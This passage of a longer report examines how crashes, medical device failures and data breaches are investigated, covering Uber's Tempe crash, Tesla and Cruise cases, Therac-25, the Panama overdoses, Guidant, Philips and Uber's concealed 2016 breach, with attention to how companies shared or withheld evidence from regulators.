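After a plane crash, the safety investigator takes custody of the flight recorders. Automated cars record far more than most aircraft, but often only the manufacturer can interpret the data, and some of it goes straight to its servers. Police usually reach a road crash first. In the United States, two federal agencies may then investigate: the NTSB, which looks for causes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, which can order recalls and impose fines.

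### The police account of the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The first police account favoured Uber. The day after the crash, police chief Sylvia Moir said that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). The police then published video from the car, in which Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reported that the county attorney had warned the police that releasing the video could harm the suspect's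 right to a fair process.

The video was also misleading, because NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much further than it suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the Volvo saw a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so a driver at 44 mph might not have noticed a person that early.

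By June the police had changed their view. They calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 42 feet short of Herzberg and found that Vasquez had looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Records they obtained with a warrant from the streaming service Hulu showed that her account was playing a talent show until about the time of the crash.

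Those records contradicted what Vasquez had told the safety investigators. In a three-hour NTSB interview, attended by Uber's lawyer and a lawyer Uber was paying to represent her, she had said that she had not been using her phones. The board had published this denial in its preliminary report, so the police could compare it with Hulu's records. The English police, by contrast, never got the Shoreham pilot's statements to safety investigators. Vasquez's lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

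### What the safety board found in the software

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
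| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
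| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history of movement. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing so.

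When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to check that the danger was real and give the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The software gave Vasquez no alert during that second, in which the car travelled about 60 feet. After the delay, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision. The software was not designed to brake hard in that situation just to reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

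The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Volvo's braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, so the real system might have done worse.

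Uber's supervision was weak too. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no safety division. It seldom checked the videos of its operators, yet it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. Wired reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash, urging them to put a second operator back in each car.

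Police seized the car and the camera's memory card within hours, but they needed Uber's staff to download data from the impounded Volvo while officers stood by. Three days after the crash, Uber told the police, NHTSA and the NTSB at a joint briefing that the software had recognised Herzberg and that avoiding her had been Vasquez's job. The NTSB's former chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told Wired that everyone needed Uber to share its findings because the software was proprietary. Investigators could check Uber's figures for speed and braking against the Volvo's own recorders, but they had no separate record of how the software had classified Herzberg.

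### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The prosecutor for Tempe's county had previously worked with Uber, so he passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 that county's attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but her short letter did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She also advised the police to have an expert analyse the video of the crash, because it probably did not show what the driver could have seen.

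Polk's decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors had other signs of problems at the company. In a recorded call, an Uber manager had told the lead detective that the company had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road, and had warned him not to expect it to be fully candid. Wired found that the call seemed to have little effect.

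Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

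The safety findings partly support each side. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The conviction therefore matches a real cause, and Vasquez had broken a clear rule. But the board also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reason to expect this after catching 18 operators, and it had removed the second person and the Volvo's braking system. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

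Only one of the people and organisations that the board had connected to the death was criminally punished. Polk may still have been right about Uber, since a weak safety culture is not in itself a crime and Arizona had no approval process for such tests that Uber could have violated. No civil court ruled on Uber's responsibility either. The company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with her parents and son.

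Uber made many of the necessary changes without a prosecution. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, begun monitoring operators in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. The NTSB had told Uber about problems during the investigation, so the company did not have to wait for the final report. Uber had also lost permission to test in Arizona, and the effect of that sanction cannot be separated from that of the NTSB's advice.

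### Tesla's removal from the Mountain View investigation

Five days after Herzberg's death, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation as a party, which meant it had to let the board handle public statements about it.

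Tesla began publishing its own account within days. It said that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive to hold the wheel, and that the car had not detected his hands on it in the six seconds before the crash. It later said that the accident could only have happened if he had not been paying attention.

Tesla and the NTSB disagreed even about who had ended the arrangement. Tesla announced late on 11 April that it had withdrawn. The next day the NTSB said it had revoked Tesla's status for releasing information before the board had checked it, and Sumwalt said he had told Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, of the decision by phone the previous evening, Fortune (2018) reported.

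According to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*, Tesla objected to a rule that stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot because it thought the rule was bad for safety, and it accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety. The NTSB replied, in a statement that Torque News reprinted in full, that releasing incomplete information encourages speculation about the cause of a crash.

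In its preliminary report in June 2018, the board said that the warnings Tesla had mentioned came more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. Tesla's statement was accurate about the final six seconds, but readers could easily have concluded that Huang had ignored warnings just before he died.

Tesla's complaint about delay was partly justified, because the final report, NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), came almost two years after the crash. But the party rules allow companies to warn customers about a fault, whereas Tesla had published information about the driver's behaviour while it faced a possible lawsuit from his family.

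The NTSB continued the investigation after removing Tesla from it. It found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention.

### What Cruise told each authority

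On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the accident as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her.

Cruise's early accounts often left out the dragging. On 3 October it met officials from the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed its cars. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to examine its conduct, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Cruise. The firm found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging aloud.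 Poor internet connections may have prevented some officials from seeing it.

Some Cruise employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were to brief regulators, so those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

| Authority | Cruise's first account | How the authority learned of the dragging | Outcome |
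|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video on 3 October; written reports after one day and ten days omitted the dragging | From the video, if officials could see it; Cruise mentioned it in its 30-day report | Consent order and $1.5 million penalty, September 2024 |
| California DMV | Video on 3 October; the DMV said it saw only the part before the dragging | From another government agency; it then obtained the full video from Cruise | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
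| California Public Utilities Commission | Reported the accident but omitted the dragging and sent no video | Cruise supplied the footage about two weeks later | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| Justice Department | No initial briefing | It examined the report Cruise had sent to NHTSA | Deferred prosecution agreement and $500,000 fine, November 2024 |

The DMV said that Cruise stopped the video at the 3 October meeting before the robotaxi began to pull over, while Cruise believed that it had shown the whole recording. The law firm's findings are consistent with both accounts, since staff may have started the full video without the officials seeing all of it. The DMV learned of the pullover from another agency. If the agencies had not shared information, Cruise might have kept its permits for longer.

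InsideEVs reported that in December 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless taxi services, ordered Cruise to explain its omissions. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise offered $75,000 to settle a case that could have cost it $1.5 million. The final penalty was small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing its permits did far more damage.

The most serious case was a criminal one, based on a safety report. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles in writing, and Cruise's first report left out the dragging. In the 2024 agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A complete report would have given prosecutors no such charge, so the case does not suggest that honest reports are dangerous to the companies that file them.

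Quinn Emanuel had reached a milder conclusion in January 2024, blaming poor leadership, mistaken judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The law firm said the evidence did not establish that staff had meant to mislead officials in the spoken briefings. This is compatible with the later agreement, which concerned the written report, but people who read only the law firm's findings might have underestimated Cruise's misconduct.

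The law firm also had a conflict of interest because, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out, its clients included both Cruise and GM. The report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's and barely covered the two companies' dealings with each other, a large gap given that GM owned about 80% of Cruise.

Still, the public learned much more than it does from most internal investigations. On 12 January 2024, a judge at the utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach the report to its settlement proposal, according to Cruise's filing with the commission. The order left Cruise little prospect of keeping the report confidential, and the company released it on 25 January. A regulator that has something a company wants can sometimes obtain an internal report without first fighting over privilege.

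Cruise's internal investigation could not establish what the remote assistance team had seen that evening, even with access to the company's staff and documents, according to Fortune (2024). It reconstructed the car's movements in detail. Cruise could fix the technical fault more easily than it could repair its relations with regulators. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

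### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the Tesla sent a package of video and sensor data to the company's servers and then deleted its own copy. The package could show what Autopilot had detected before the impact. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator asked Tesla for crash data and received some records, but not this package. The victims' lawyers later asked for it too, and Tesla told them it did not have the data.

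Some data remained on the car's computer after the deletion. The lawyers obtained a copy of the computer's memory, and an anonymous hacker recovered enough of it to show that the package had existed and had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) described the hacker's part in the case.

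Police in Tempe had obtained warrants for Uber's data within hours, but the Florida investigator relied on Tesla to answer a request. With a warrant, the investigator might have obtained the package in 2019, but only if the investigator had known to ask for it and Tesla had searched its servers properly.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put most of the blame on McGee and about one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant rather than repay a loss.

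Tesla has said that it made an honest mistake and had not thought the data existed. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the evidence about missing data was irrelevant and had misled the jury, and that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features. The first argument has some merit, because losing or hiding data in 2019 could not have caused the crash. But the recovered data was relevant, since it helped experts reconstruct the last moments before the impact.

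Electrek reported that in October 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations connected with the data. In February 2026 she upheld the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla has appealed the verdict. In July 2026 several business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the appeal court to throw it out, arguing among other things that it would force manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending that summer (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

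The case brought out evidence that the police had failed to get, but the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the case depended on a specialist who could read a damaged record. A family with less money or a less persistent lawyer might have accepted Tesla's answer.

### Federal inquiries in 2026

Both federal agencies have investigated Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the company recalled its software in December. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026 into similar incidents in Austin, Texas.

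The agencies' investigations overlap, but their powers differ. NHTSA decides whether a defect requires a recall, while the NTSB can examine why Waymo's testing missed the problem and recommend changes to other companies or to NHTSA. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised NHTSA for not requiring companies to submit safety assessments before testing automated cars. In Austin, cameras on the school buses had filmed Waymo's cars passing, so investigators also had evidence that did not come from the company.

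On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NHTSA announced an investigation three days later. It had already opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which driver assistance may have played a part, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB had joined by 24 June, and Harris County's police were conducting their own inquiry.

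The NTSB published preliminary findings on 15 July, less than four weeks after the crash. Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which requires an attentive driver. *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026) reported that this agreed with the county investigators' findings. If both investigations relied on the car's own data, however, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used independent sources.

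The driver faces a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla, according to NewsRadio 1360 KKTX's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026). The preliminary findings suggest that the software did not cause the acceleration, but they do not show why the driver pressed the pedal or whether a better design would have prevented the crash. A Texas prosecutor has to show that the driver was reckless, while the family's claim against Tesla may depend more on the design.

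## Medical device failures

When a medical device injures a patient, the hospital sees the injury, but the manufacturer knows how it works and receives complaints from other hospitals. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and learns about most failures from manufacturers' reports. If these organisations don't share what they know, each may treat a repeated failure as an isolated case.

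### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiotherapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had 11 of the machines in use. Leveson and Turner described the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They drew on lawsuits and on US and Canadian government files, but had little information about how AECL had developed its software.

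The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it hit a target with an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could severely burn the patient. Earlier models had independent hardware to prevent this, but AECL relied largely on software in the Therac-25.

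| Overdose | What the hospital knew | What AECL knew | What the FDA knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Its physicist suspected the machine | The physicist's questions, then a lawsuit | Nothing until after the Tyler overdoses |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A radiation injury, within days | The injury; it blamed a switch | That the machine had a problem; it audited the repair |
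| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | An unexplained striped burn | The hospital's suspicion, which it rejected | No report appears in the study |
| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | An injured patient and an unexplained error code | The same | Texas officials told it about the Tyler cases, on a date the study does not give |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | How to reproduce the fault | The same, after the hospital explained it | AECL's accident report of 15 April |
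| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | A second striped burn | A second software fault | Both software faults |

The Marietta patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient eventually lost a breast and the use of her arm. Still's suspicion went no further than AECL, because American rules then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the FDA.

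AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton failure either, but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the machines were now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. In its letter to American hospitals, AECL told them to check the turntable but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. Canada's radiation regulator also wanted the machine to shut down completely after a dose error, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing one key. AECL only cut the number of times operators could continue this way from five to three.

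Staff at Yakima then relied on AECL's claim. They X-rayed their patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched her burn, and they asked AECL about the injury. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had "apparently" been no similar cases, and the staff recorded the cause as unknown. AECL already knew about Hamilton when it replied, and it may also have known about the Marietta lawsuit. AECL said it received the lawsuit in March 1986, but the Tyler hospital's physicist reported that it had official notice in November 1985.

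AECL engineers gave the Tyler hospital the same assurance a month later and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found none and put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, who died within three weeks. The patient it had overdosed in March died that summer.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed. She had entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. If she finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software kept the beam settings for X-rays but moved the turntable to the position for electrons. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the operator had to type quickly.

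Sharing the earlier reports would probably have led hospitals to stop using the machine sooner, but it might not have revealed the software fault. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the first three overdoses. The older Therac-20 provides better evidence that sharing reports helps. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and tested his own Therac-20, which blew fuses whenever new students started using it. He found the same software error. The machine's hardware had stopped the beam each time, so the fault had seemed a nuisance. Borger told the FDA, which warned other Therac-20 users.

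The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986. It also made AECL write to hospitals again, because the company's first warning had not described the defect or its dangers. But hospitals kept using the machines while the FDA and AECL exchanged drafts of a repair plan. In January 1987, a different software fault caused an overdose in a second Yakima patient, who died in April. An AECL manager said that the planned changes, not yet installed, would have prevented the overdose. The FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment only after this overdose.

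In March 1987 the hospitals, AECL, and US and Canadian regulators finally met to review all six accidents. According to Leveson and Turner, a Canadian regulator said the group reached agreement in one day. AECL still refused to show hospitals its source code.

Lawsuits produced some of the best evidence about the accidents, including sworn testimony from the Tyler operator and AECL's quality manager. But one case settled before lawyers could question the programmer who wrote the software, and AECL's staff could not describe his training. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report device injuries too, after its auditors found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

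### The Panama overdoses

Between August 2000 and March 2001, Panama's National Oncology Institute gave 28 cancer patients too much radiation. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) reports that 23 of them had died by August 2005, at least 18 from the effects of the radiation. Borrás, a medical physicist, had led the dose calculations for the Pan American Health Organization.

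The institute used software from an American company, Multidata, to calculate how long each treatment should last. The software allowed for up to four blocks that shield healthy tissue from the beam, but one doctor wanted to use five. The institute's physicists therefore traced all the blocks as one shape with an inner and an outer outline. If they traced both outlines in the same direction, the software calculated a treatment time about twice the correct length. The software gave no warning, and nobody at the institute checked the result by hand.

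The technical inquiry moved quickly. In March 2001 the institute's physicists identified the 28 patients, and by the end of April experts from a Texas cancer centre had explained the software error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, sent a team in late May. The IAEA said at the time that Panama's health ministry had agreed to share the lessons urgently with other countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned American users in its *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) before it had the full details.

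The experts' report, the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama*, came out in August 2001. It questioned whether Multidata's instructions were clear enough and recommended that hospitals test new procedures and check computer calculations by hand. It expressly did not address "questions of responsibility, legal or otherwise".

A criminal inquiry was already under way. Special prosecutor Cristóbal Arboleda had ordered an autopsy for any patient who died after an overdose, according to *Panama orders autopsies of radiation accident victims*, an article on the medical imaging news site AuntMinnie. The autopsies could also help the doctors, because the IAEA's experts had too little information to determine the cause of two of the first eight deaths.

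In August 2001 prosecutors charged three of the institute's former employees with "homicide by imprudence" for changing the treatment method without their supervisors' approval, according to AuntMinnie's *Panama charges technologists with manslaughter*. The IAEA team had heard that the physicists made the change to meet a doctor's request. Both accounts could be true if the doctor asked for a fifth block but never approved the way the physicists entered it. Unlike the prosecution, the technical inquiry also examined why the hospital had no procedure for testing the change.

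The two technical accounts differ on how easy the mistake was to spot. According to the IAEA, the software drew the same diagram whether or not the user entered the blocks correctly. Borrás wrote that the physicists should have recognised the unusual shape of the radiation dose map. The accounts may describe different displays, but their disagreement matters in a negligence trial.

In November 2004 a court convicted two of the physicists, sentenced them to four years in prison and barred them from their profession for seven years. It acquitted the third. La Estrella's *The low cost of lives* later reported that a judge had replaced the prison terms with fines of between $7,300 and $14,600. The newspaper listed all three physicists as convicted, so a higher court presumably overturned the acquittal.

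Prosecutors did not charge the institute or its five radiation oncologists. Much of the evidence about Multidata was in the United States. When FDA inspectors visited the company in 2001, they found it had received at least six earlier complaints about calculation errors involving blocks, and that the newest version of its software could make the same mistake. In 2003 the FDA obtained an injunction that stopped Multidata from making and selling radiotherapy devices in the United States. Patients sued the company in Missouri and Panama, but courts in both places dismissed the cases on procedural grounds. A Multidata manager told Baseline, a technology magazine, that he thought the physicists had been negligent.

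The convictions' effect on error reporting in Panama is uncertain because nobody appears to have counted reports before and after them. But the institute's physicists identified the overdosed patients, and all three of them later stood trial, so a physicist at another hospital who found a similar mistake would have had good reason to ask for a lawyer before telling anyone.

The health ministry's penalties may have had a similar effect. In August 2001 it dismissed two of the physicists and barred them from their profession for life, according to AuntMinnie's *Panama to review employee sanctions following nuclear accident* (2001). Both patients and doctors complained that the penalties unfairly targeted individuals rather than the hospital's procedures. Panama also had few people to replace them. The three defendants were among only four people in the country qualified for the work, according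 to Baseline, which cited the newspaper La Prensa.

Courts can punish people for hiding an error rather than making it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Imaging community reflects on French radiation scandal* reports that, after prison sentences over radiotherapy overdoses in Épinal, France, experts said attempts to conceal the errors made the case so grave. Prosecuting concealment gives hospital staff a reason to report mistakes, whereas the Panamanian defendants were charged over the mistake itself.

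### Guidant's defibrillators

Guidant, an American manufacturer, knew by 2002 that one of its implanted defibrillators could short-circuit. A defibrillator delivers a shock when the heart develops a dangerous rhythm, so a patient may not discover that it has failed until they need the shock. Guidant corrected the design that year but kept selling units it had already made and did not tell doctors about the fault.

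In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with one of these devices, died while cycling in Utah. His cardiologists, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, learned from Guidant that it knew of 25 similar failures and did not plan to warn other doctors. The company argued that failures were rare and that surgery to replace a working device carried risks. That was a serious medical argument, but it was for doctors and patients to weigh, and they couldn't do so without knowing about the fault. Maron and Hauser went to The New York Times. Guidant wrote to doctors in May, just before the newspaper published the story, and recalls followed in June.

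Guidant then commissioned an independent panel led by Robert Myerburg, a cardiologist at the University of Miami. Its report, published in March 2006, criticised the company for focusing on how often devices failed and too little on what a failure could do to a patient. It recommended that outside doctors advise on such decisions. The panel could explain how the company had reached its decision, but it could not compel testimony or punish anyone.

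The criminal investigation took four years and covered three models, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*. In April 2010 Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours. It had given the FDA a false and misleading report about one model and had not told the agency about a safety correction to another line, MPR News reported in *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010). As in the Cruise case, the crime was misleading the regulator, not building a faulty product.

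Judge Donovan Frank at first rejected the plea agreement because it did not include probation. In 2011 he sentenced the company to pay more than $296 million and serve three years' probation, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. Prosecutors charged no individuals. By then Boston Scientific owned Guidant, so the shareholders who paid the penalty were largely not those who had owned Guidant when it failed to report the safety problems.

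### Philips breathing machines

In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of ventilators and machines for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and patients could then inhale particles or gases from it.

FDA inspectors visited the company's American factory later that year. They found at least 14 assessments or test reports, dated from April 2016 to January 2021, showing that the company knew of problems with the foam. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips had sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam breaking down. From then until September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 that mentioned a death.

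Those figures cannot show how many people the foam harmed. Publicity about the recall and lawsuits encouraged people to report, and many patients already had serious illnesses. Philips has said that later tests found no appreciable harm to health from most of the machines, though the FDA considered its testing inadequate. The 14 documents are stronger evidence of delay than the later surge in reports, because they predate the publicity. If the FDA had seen the first of them in 2016, it could have asked for the tests years earlier.

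### England's protected interviews

Most people who could explain these failures worked for an organisation that faced a lawsuit or a penalty. England has tried to make it easier for health care staff to speak openly. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which opened in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022, examines safety problems without assigning blame and can compel people to answer questions.

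The Act bars the body from disclosing material it holds for an investigation, including interview notes, documents and equipment, unless it is already public. Disclosing it unlawfully is an offence. Investigators may still pass on what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients, and their published reports can use protected material when safety requires it.

Anyone else who wants the material, including a coroner, must apply to the High Court. The court may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to safety and the risk of deterring people from speaking to investigators in future. Air accident investigators have similar protection, but a hospital patient's family differs from most crash victims' relatives because the hospital that treated the patient also holds the medical records, and its staff may be the only witnesses.

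Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for harmed patients, objected that a family might never learn what staff had told investigators about a relative's death. English hospitals have a separate duty to tell patients or their families about serious harm, and families can still request medical records. But suppose a nurse tells an investigator that she silenced an alarm, and no record mentions it. The investigator can use her account to recommend a better alarm, while the family may not learn who silenced it. Evidence on whether protecting these accounts makes staff more candid has to come from the surveys and hospital disclosure programmes.

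In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the Health Services Safety Investigations Body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Staff might then doubt that their interviews would stay separate from enforcement, even if the law did not change.

### Adverse event reports about AI devices

The FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report the cases they learn of, and patients and doctors may report them too. Researchers have used the database to look for failures of devices that contain AI, such as software that marks suspected tumours on scans.

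Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled medical devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108, about a quarter, might involve the AI. Another 148 did not contain enough information to tell. The proportion of real AI failures could therefore be much lower than a quarter or as high as about 60%.

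An earlier study, *More than algorithms* by Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), examined 266 events reported between 2015 and 2021. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to have harmed a patient. Such mistakes may be undercounted, because manufacturers usually write the reports and may never learn what a doctor did with the device's output.

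*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. A device with no reports may be safe, or it may have few users or make errors that nobody recognises as device failures.

When a radiologist misses a small bleed on a brain scan that software also checked, the hospital may record a missed diagnosis months later without connecting it to the software. Even if someone files a report, investigators need the original scan, the software version, what appeared on the screen and when the radiologist looked at it. The software might have missed the bleed, or marked it in a window the radiologist had closed. If it missed the bleed, the radiologist might have looked less carefully because the software had found nothing.

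A MAUDE report seldom contains this evidence. Its main account of the event is a short narrative, and privacy rules may keep the manufacturer from obtaining the scan. The manufacturer may also have updated the software by the time anyone asks about the event. At Tyler, by contrast, Hager and the operator could still use the same machine to repeat what the operator had typed.

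## Data breaches and cyberattacks

People may not know that hackers have copied their data until the company tells them, whereas hospital staff can see that a machine has burned a patient. The company is also the victim of a crime, so it may be helping the police find the hackers while a regulator investigates whether the company's security was good enough.

### The breach that Uber hid

In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's online storage in code posted publicly and copied data about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began investigating the company's data security. Uber then hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and he testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data.

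In October 2016 hackers got in by almost the same route, according to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's judgment in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025). This time they took the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the hack. Sullivan's team tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws, and omitted that the hackers had downloaded data. Sullivan kept all this from Uber's general counsel and approved new statements telling the FTC that the stored data was encrypted.

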